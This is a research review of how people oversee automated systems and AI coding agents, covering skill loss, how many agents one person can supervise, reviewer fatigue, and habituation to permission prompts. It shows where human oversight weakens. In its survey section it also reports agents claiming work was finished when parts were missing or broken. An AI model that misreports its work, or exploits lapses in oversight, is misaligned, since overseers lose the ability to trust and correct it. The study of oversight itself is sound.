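In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. But the experiment didn't measure how well they would take over from the automation.

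Most coding agents already cross the line from diagnosing a fault to choosing its repair. A developer who agrees on the plan with the agent beforehand still makes part of that choice. One who only approves finished changes is formally in charge, but is closer to the participants who received the expert system's decision. On this evidence, level 5 in the table may protect understanding less than its position suggests.

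The meta-analysis found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. This is evidence against the common advice, which Endsley and Kiris had favoured, to choose a medium level. If an overseer will never have to take over, a higher degree of automation may be the right choice. Many office tasks are like this, since the user loses only a few minutes if an agent fails to format a report. Where someone must be able to step in, the meta-analysis supports leaving that person some of the decisions.

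### Do professionals suffer the same losses?

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the meta-analysis offers little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Across the four, more automation improved performance for airline pilots, worsened it in one military experiment and made no significant difference in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that more automation reduced it.

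In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear operating crews test a pressure relief system in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews followed computerised procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. While they worked, a valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but neither workload nor the handling of the fault changed significantly.

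Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve failed, but the automated procedures kept working, so the crews never had to manage without them or catch their mistakes. A tool that helps people handle faults could well improve their performance if the tool itself keeps working. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal operation offset any losses during a failure.

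The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure of automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define failure too narrowly. An automatic system can work exactly as designed and still do harm because a sensor gives it false data. Similarly, an agent may follow a company's outdated instructions perfectly and still break the website. An experiment in which the machine simply stops would be little help in predicting whether an overseer would notice this kind of failure.

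The measure of awareness is harder to defend. After each session, the crews rated which plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The questionnaire may therefore have measured knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state. Even a sound measure of awareness would be a limited guide to performance, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

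Only eight crews took part, too few to rule out a difference that matters in practice. Every crew met a stuck valve in each of its four sessions, so the later faults are unlikely to have surprised anyone. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, but experienced operators may recognise a risk that did not show up in four short sessions.

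Professionals may still face the trade-off despite the control-room experiment, but the laboratory experiments do not measure how large it would be for them. Accident investigators have often named loss of awareness as a possible cause of aircraft accidents, so training does not make people immune. But accident reports cannot show how often crews handled similar failures well.

Most people who oversee AI agents don't closely resemble either the laboratory participants or the nuclear crews. They know their own field better than a student knows a simulator, but few have trained for automation failures as nuclear crews do. Like many of the laboratory participants, they also have other work competing for their attention, which the nuclear crews did not. The laboratory results therefore probably apply to them better than the nuclear results do, particularly when an agent works in a field they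 know less well.

### Does skill fade?

These experiments were too short to test Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills they don't use. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

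In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

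Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

The before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because no comparable group of doctors went without AI throughout. The doctors may also have been more hurried or more tired in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Either the patients had fewer adenomas, or something besides the absence of AI was making the doctors miss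 more.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, especially as the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unaided during that period. They may instead have got used to a marker drawing their eyes to suspicious places, and so changed how they looked at the screen. That habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of ability. The study could not show which had happened, because it did not record eye movements or follow the doctors after they stopped using AI.

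If AI did cause the decline, keeping people in charge of decisions is not enough to protect their skills. The colonoscopy system only pointed out possible growths, and the doctor still judged each one and decided what to do. It automated analysis rather than action, which is supposed to be safer. A developer who writes every fix but lets an agent find all the bugs might likewise get worse at finding them.

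The clearest measurement among developers concerns skills they never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is much of the work of overseeing coding agents. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

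Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy records. But it covered only one short session with an assistant that answered questions, so it cannot show how months of supervising agents affect an experienced developer. Developers who asked the assistant to explain the code tended to score better than those who had it write everything, but they chose their own approach and may have differed in other ways. The experiment supports Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators more than her claim that experts lose their skills, because these developers were still learning what they would need to know to check an agent's work.

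## How many agents can one person supervise?

In most of the experiments described so far, each person supervised a single automated system, but a developer with three coding agents has to divide their attention among them. Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working at once.

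### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its operator sets and stops when it reaches a tree or a rock. Until it stops, the operator can ignore it. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it back to working acceptably alone. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

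IT ÷ (NT + IT)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all the time the operator has:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes before it needs the developer, who then spends three minutes on it. The agent takes up three minutes in every 15, or 20% of the developer's time, so the developer can supervise five such agents, a fan-out of 5. At any moment, four agents are working and the developer is dealing with the fifth.

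*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how much free time a robot leaves its operator for other robots or tasks. It treats that time as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface.

Agents that can work alone for longer may not let each person supervise more of them, because longer runs also produce more work to check. If the agent's runs lengthen to 60 minutes and each review takes 30, the formula gives a fan-out of 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or 3, down from 5. To keep it at 5, the developer would have to review an hour's work in 15 minutes.

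Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot that took its instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator ended up with less free time. They also point out that making a robot slower lengthens its neglect time, the time it can be left unattended, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The length of an unattended run is therefore a poor measure of how much attention an agent saves.

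### Why agents wait

The simple formula assumes that no agent ever waits for its overseer. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time (WT), which counts against the operator in the same way as interaction time:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

An agent may wait because the overseer is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. If the agent in the example waits three minutes each time, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (12 ÷ 6 + 1).

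This correction is rough. An agent that waits unnoticed loses working time but takes none of the developer's, so adding its wait to the developer's time exaggerates how busy the developer is. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

Waiting time also increases with the number of agents, because more agents make longer queues. The table shows this for the same developer, using a standard queueing model in which working and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially) around averages of 12 and three minutes. This assumes that the developer notices every request immediately and has no other work.

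| Agents | Average wait in the queue | Developer busy | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 minutes | 55% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 minutes | 69% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 minutes | 80% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 9.8 minutes | 97% | 3.9 |

Going from five agents to eight adds only about 0.7 of an agent's work, and with eight, each request waits almost ten minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. This developer reaches that point with about four agents, although the simple formula allows five.

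### Four aircraft and one operator

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had some flying experience. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking a series of targets. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operator changed the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone did one half-hour session with seven such changes and one with 13.

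The experiment compared four planning displays, with three people using each. One display listed the schedule in a table, and another drew it as a coloured timeline. A third added to the timeline by highlighting busy periods ahead and recommending ways to relieve them. The fourth, the most automated, armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting came from problems the operators had apparently not noticed. These accounted for 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for the operator's own work on a problem. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, while others let an aircraft fly into a danger zone. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

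Unexpectedly, users of the display that recommended changes became so absorbed in smoothing out the schedule ahead that they overlooked aircraft in trouble at that moment, and long queues built up late in the harder session. Following one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict for them to fix. A dashboard that constantly suggests better ways to arrange an agent's tasks might distract a developer in the same way.

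Only three people used each display, so the comparisons between displays are weak. In the harder session, unnoticed waiting differed significantly between the display with recommendations and the most automated one, but the displays did not differ significantly overall. The 264 seconds are probably an overestimate, because the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was doing nothing else, even if the operator was thinking about it without touching the mouse.

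Every operator controlled four aircraft, so the experiment could not show at what number people start to fail. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on the level of autonomy. These ranges are too wide to give a general limit for AI agents.

### The cost of switching

An overseer who turns to a waiting agent must understand its situation before solving its problem. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the instruction. They suspected that understanding the situation does most to limit how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots become, because the operator has to work out the robot's situation again after every switch. This is harder with robots of different kinds,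 since the operator must also recall what each one can do.

Software can help the operator choose which robot to attend to. It might send them to the robot making the least progress, but then it would keep sending them back to one with a broken wheel that they should abandon. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that an operator sent to a robot without knowing why may take longer to understand what is wrong.

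None of these robot and aircraft studies reliably measured the time lost to switching. Cummings and Mitchell tried to separate it from the rest of the interaction, but their records of mouse movements showed only when an operator selected an aircraft, not when the operator had understood its situation and begun to solve the problem.

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) puts his own ceiling at three or four coding agents in a typical session. Each time he switches between them, he has to recall where the task started, which approach the agent chose and which earlier decisions limit what it can do now. He is often still catching up when the next agent needs his attention. Two agents on unfamiliar design problems tire him more than four on routine changes. This is one person's experience, but it fits the formula, because a harder problem takes longer to understand,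 which lengthens the interaction.

### Who decides how long an agent can be neglected?

Neglect time depends on the person as well as the agent. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner. A nervous developer who checks an agent every five minutes gives it a short neglect time, even if it could have worked alone for an hour. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because they mix the robot's capability with human behaviour in this way. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement model and reports that it is more accurate than models based on neglect time.

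An agent may also stop doing useful work long before anyone notices. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end, so its speed looks excellent until it has to turn back. Similarly, a coding agent may spend an hour steadily building the wrong feature. If the developer measures neglect time by how long the agent stays busy, fan-out will look much higher than it is.

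### An experiment with coding agents

Long and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many coding agents developers can handle. Most of the 14 developers they interviewed ran two to four sessions at once, usually three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one described handing small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. They opened extra sessions mainly to fill the time spent waiting for one agent.

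The fan-out formula assumes that the agents' tasks are independent, but these developers had to arrange that themselves. Eleven of the 14 split up their code or tasks to keep agents from interfering with each other. One found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling it took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside ordinary coding agents. It shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes how to divide them among agents. While the agents work, it keeps summaries of each session and displays their progress on a dashboard. A card on the dashboard blinks when an agent asks a question, reports an error or has been inactive for a long time.

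They tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers from their own company, nearly all of whom described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes for six programming tasks with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for six similar tasks with ordinary coding tools. The order varied between participants. The table gives the averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

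| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing that an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

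Throughput rose by 63%, and developers used about one more agent at their busiest moment. These gains and the improvements in tracking effort and noticing were statistically significant, but the changes in perceived control and in success at redirecting agents were not. An experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement in control. Still, control and redirecting success each changed by less than half a point, while the ratings for effort and noticing improved by about two points or more.

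This pattern makes sense if the dashboard helps with only some parts of an interaction. It helps developers notice a waiting agent and choose which one to look at, but they still have to work out what the agent has done and what it should do next. When asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. Some said keeping track by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation" of the work.

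The number of agents in use rose by 41%, less than throughput did, so better planning may also have contributed. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in throughput, while improvements in monitoring showed no significant link to it. This evidence is weak because the sample was so small, and the experiment tested the tool as a whole, so it cannot show which part helped.

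Twenty minutes is also too short for a developer to forget much about a session, which probably makes switching look easier than it is in a full working day. More seriously, nobody had to review the code or merge it into a larger project. The researchers checked that completed tasks matched actual changes in the code, but they did not measure how well developers verified the work. Reviewing takes up much of the interaction time in real projects. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep about three agents busy with the tool's help, but it does not show whether they can also check what those agents produce.

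### How much would the overseer have to read?

The earlier comparison between an agent's output speed and a person's reading speed combines two sources. Long and colleagues take the output speed from *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), who recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Zhu and colleagues wanted to help engineers run such systems more efficiently and did not study readers.

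Long and colleagues calculated the reading speed themselves from an average of 238 words per minute for adults reading English non-fiction silently, counting a token as three quarters of a word. People probably read unfamiliar code more slowly than prose, so the gap may be wider while an agent is writing. But an agent also spends time running tests and other tools, and it produces no text while it waits for them to finish. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded contained about 100 tool calls each on average, so the gap over a whole run may be much smaller than six to nine times.

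The total amount of text is more useful for estimating fan-out. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a single user task leads to roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of text from Claude. Reading that much takes over 13 minutes at 238 words per minute. If the agent needs 12 minutes to produce it, the simple formula gives a fan-out of about 1.9, so a person who read everything could not keep up with even two agents.

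With three such agents, the developer has at most six minutes for each one in every 18-minute cycle, enough to read less than half of its output. Reading for all of that time would leave none to think about the output, answer questions or do any other work. Developers can manage three agents only because they leave much of the text unread.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars have far fewer people per machine. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though the number on the road is probably lower because some of the fleet will be charging or under repair.

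Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride, including idle time. The assistants cannot be watching whole journeys unless they handle several cars at once.

Waymo confirms that its assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends an assistant a specific question, and the driving system can accept or reject the assistant's advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company's statement to Congress that it has not used remote driving to perform driving tasks. A remote driver can't neglect the car for more than a moment, so their fan-out is close to 1. Tesla does allow its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat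 Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all refused to answer. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how long a car runs between requests or how busy the assistants are. Staffing ratios may also reflect politics as much as how many cars a person can supervise. The website Human Progress, a second-hand source, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because of worries about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule.

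Answering requests is easier to share than continuous monitoring. If one assistant is busy, another can take the next request, whereas the developer in the earlier example is usually the only person who knows what the agents are supposed to do. A car that cannot reach an assistant can often pull over and wait, and the companies told Markey's office they design their cars to do so. The assistants also deal with similar problems all day, while a developer may have to switch from a database to a page layout.

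The remote assistant still has to understand the situation quickly. Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Every company had said its cars would reject dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

A system based on requests also depends on the machine recognising when it needs help. A coding agent that stops to ask which database to use is like a Waymo car asking about a blocked lane. If the agent misunderstands its instructions and deletes the wrong records without asking, a developer who only answers questions won't find out. One person could supervise dozens of coding agents this way only if the agents reliably asked for help before making serious mistakes, or if something other than that person caught the mistakes they didn't ask about.

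## How tiring is it to supervise AI agents at work?

The fan-out formula doesn't account for mental fatigue, which builds up as the work goes on. A developer who can keep three agents busy for 20 minutes, as in Long and colleagues' experiment, may not be able to do it all week.

Some experienced developers find supervising agents exhausting. Simon Willison, who writes about AI and programming, said on a podcast that he finds managing four agents at a time "mentally exhausting" and often feels "wiped out" by 11 a.m., according to the technology site Built In. Osmani blames part of his own tiredness on "background vigilance", the worry that an agent he hasn't checked for 20 minutes may be going wrong. He now sets a time limit for each session before starting any agents, and gives each agent a task whose output he can review in half an hour. These accounts come from enthusiasts who run several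 agents and write about it, so they aren't evidence of how common such exhaustion is.

### The "brain fry" survey

In January 2026, the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. The results appeared that March in the *Harvard Business Review* as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. The researchers asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that exceeded their cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*.

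The word "ever" makes the 14% figure hard to interpret, because someone who had one bad afternoon counts the same as someone who is exhausted every day. Respondents also had to judge whether AI had caused their tiredness. And the question combines using AI with overseeing it, so the 14% is not the share of overseers who get tired.

HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports a rate of 25.9% in marketing, 17.8% in engineering and software development, and 5.6% in legal work. The gap between marketing and software could be due to chance. The 12 job groups listed averaged at most 124 respondents each, and in a group of that size the margin of error around the developers' figure is about seven percentage points either way. The gap is therefore only weak evidence against running agents being the main cause, even though developers took up agents early and would probably have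 the highest rate if it were.

Workers who had to monitor, check or correct their AI tools a lot reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did so little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. These differences are moderate. On a five-point scale, for example, 12% more fatigue would raise an average rating from 3.0 to about 3.4.

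Using AI can require high oversight even when no agent is involved. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with an agent that completes administrative tasks. By that standard, a worker who leaves an agent alone has low oversight and should feel less tired, even if the agent is making mistakes.

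Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks reported less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue. daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents*, a short second-hand summary, reports a 15% reduction in burnout. The researchers explain that burnout questionnaires mostly cover physical and emotional distress, while acute mental fatigue comes from overtaxing attention and working memory. Removing dull work may therefore improve people's mood without making it less tiring to check an AI's output.

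In BCG's survey, people who reported brain fry also reported making major errors 39% more often and minor errors 11% more often. This doesn't establish BCG's claim that brain fry "can increase employee errors", because the errors were self-reported and each person answered only once. The fatigue may not have come before the mistakes, and an overloaded job could also cause both. Fatigue was higher among workers who felt pressed by their teams to use AI or expected their employer to demand more work because of it. Workers whose employers valued work-life balance reported less strain, even if they used AI heavily.

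BCG also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on reorganising work around AI, which the article recommends. The answers may still be accurate, but independent researchers should repeat the survey before anyone relies on its percentages.

### Three tools or three agents?

In the survey's best-known result, respondents rated their productivity higher with a second AI tool, slightly higher again with a third, and lower with a fourth. Some commentators applied this finding about tools to agents. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain* describes workers "using four or more AI agents simultaneously". The researchers are partly to blame, since HCAMag quotes them warning of losses "after the use of three AI agents at the same time".

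The number of AI tools a person uses can be very different from the number of agents they supervise. A developer running three Claude Code sessions supervises three agents with one tool. A marketer who uses a chatbot, an image generator, a transcription service and a grammar checker has four tools but may not supervise any agents.

The peak at three tools is based on people's opinions of their own productivity, and those who use four tools may have different jobs from those who use two. It therefore does not establish a limit on tools, let alone agents. The mistake of reading it as a limit on agents may have spread so easily because it resembles Osmani's personal ceiling of three or four agents.

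### Lighter workload, demanding supervision

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily. Most said agents reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort their tasks required (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload and also rated at least five activities this demanding.

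Developers most often gave these high ratings to understanding and checking code they hadn't written (59%), followed by tracking changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%) and coping with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). The doubt is understandable, because 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Automation can reduce the amount of work while making what remains harder, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants. A developer who used to spend eight hours writing a feature might now spend four hours checking an agent's version, but those four hours may consist only of difficult judgments, without the easy stretches of typing. One respondent wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". The ratings covered only supervision, however, so they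 don't show whether these developers would have found writing the same code less demanding.

The survey also offers some evidence that developers who find supervision more demanding check code less carefully. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree slightly more, with a rank correlation of 0.24 on a scale from −1 to +1. The link is weak and could run in either direction. Tired developers may let code through, or developers who don't understand the code may find supervision harder.

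Developers who carefully reviewed the code agents wrote did not always closely review what the agents did while writing it. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

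The 61% therefore includes people who approve only one type of request without close review, perhaps a harmless web search. Wu and colleagues accept that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. But developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Experiments are needed to determine whether fatigue, habit or sensible judgment explains these approvals.

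The sample may also understate how tiring agents are. Only current users could take part, so it left out anyone who had given up agents because they were exhausting. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of other software professionals, many described extra work, frustration or fatigue, while one said AI had made their work "much easier".

### Where the saved time goes

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that employees at one American technology company used any time that agents saved them to take on more work rather than rest. Ye observed the company, which has about 200 employees, for eight months and interviewed more than 40 people. She described the results in an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

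Employees started doing tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and some ran several agents in the background while they did other things. Often nobody had asked them to do this. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Willison (2026) writes that the study matches his own experience of an "exhausting" productivity boost.

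The loss of pauses may matter most for oversight. In Mackworth's clock test, half an hour's rest was enough to restore participants' ability to detect signals. The test is only a rough guide to reviewing code, but a developer who starts another agent in every gap gets no rest.

Ye was most surprised that people spoke of momentum and new abilities while working with AI, yet some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back over a longer period. A questionnaire given right after a session might therefore miss strain that people notice only later.

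The study covered one company, had no comparison group, and is still in progress. Ye warns that constant switching and reduced recovery can impair judgment and increase errors, but she doesn't describe measuring judgment or errors. Rogelberg still reports that the extra work led to more burnout and made the workplace less efficient in the long run. The observations are good evidence that people took on more work, but much weaker evidence of how it affected them.

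### When the code to review doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what 802 developers at a software company did from January 2024 to April 2026, rather than their reports of how they felt. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The table compares the company before the increase with the end of the study.

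| Measure | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. That is what one would expect if each person could carefully review only a fixed number and clicked "approve" on the rest.

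There are other explanations. A reviewer may read a change closely and have no comments. The company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was due to the company's decision rather than reviewer fatigue.

He and colleagues also found no signs of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. These coarse measures miss undiscovered faults and code that works but is hard to maintain. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that less human review must quickly lead to disaster.

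The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and set a public target, so human review may have fallen unusually sharply there. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

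### Does tiredness make oversight worse?

The claims that oversight is tiring, that supervision is demanding and that a fourth tool lowers productivity all rely on self-reports. These are reasonable evidence of how tired people feel, which matters to workers and to employers who want to keep them, but poor evidence of how well people check an agent's work. Even the data on extra errors linked to brain fry rely on people remembering their mistakes.

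Records of behaviour support the claims that reviewers face more code, comment on a smaller share of it and work more outside normal hours. But He and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and they had no list of the errors that reviewers should have caught. None of these studies therefore shows that overseers who feel exhausted miss more of their agents' mistakes, though that is plausible.

Researchers could test for fatigue by planting known errors in agents' work, then comparing how often the same overseers catch them, and how often they flag correct work, in the morning and late in the afternoon. The overseers could also rate their fatigue at both times. Company records could offer a clue with less effort. If approvals without comment became more common after a long run of reviews, fatigue might be the reason, but reviewers might also be saving the easy changes for last.

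## Do people examine the actions they approve?

Anthropic has planted errors to test one part of oversight, the permission prompt, in which an agent asks its user to allow an action before carrying it out. The user can then prevent harm instead of finding it afterwards, but only if they read the prompt.

### What a permission prompt shows

To run a command, a coding agent's language model writes a request to use a tool. The program around the model, known as the harness, checks the request against a set of rules, then carries out the action, blocks it or asks the user for approval. The user can usually allow the action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse.

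*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems on the market. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A single task, such as reorganising a website's login code, can therefore produce dozens of prompts.

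Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that the agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In ChatGPT, they found no way to approve actions in advance in the ordinary chat mode, or to set permissions for the remote browser that its agent mode operates.

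An approval prompt normally shows the command but not its effects. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command. The user had to read code to find out that the change was trivial. Short commands can be even less informative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

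### Why repetition dulls attention

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often a person has seen the same thing, and it can build up over days. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people who saw computer security warnings over a five-day workweek. Their attention to the warnings declined but recovered at least partly between days. In a second experiment, people installed phone apps over three weeks and heeded the permission warnings less and less. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

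How often people ignore a warning depends on its design and the danger it describes, as well as on repetition. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that browser users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a tenth of Firefox's.

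Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which displays an alert when a drug may be unsafe for a patient. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. But an override can be the right decision. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies.

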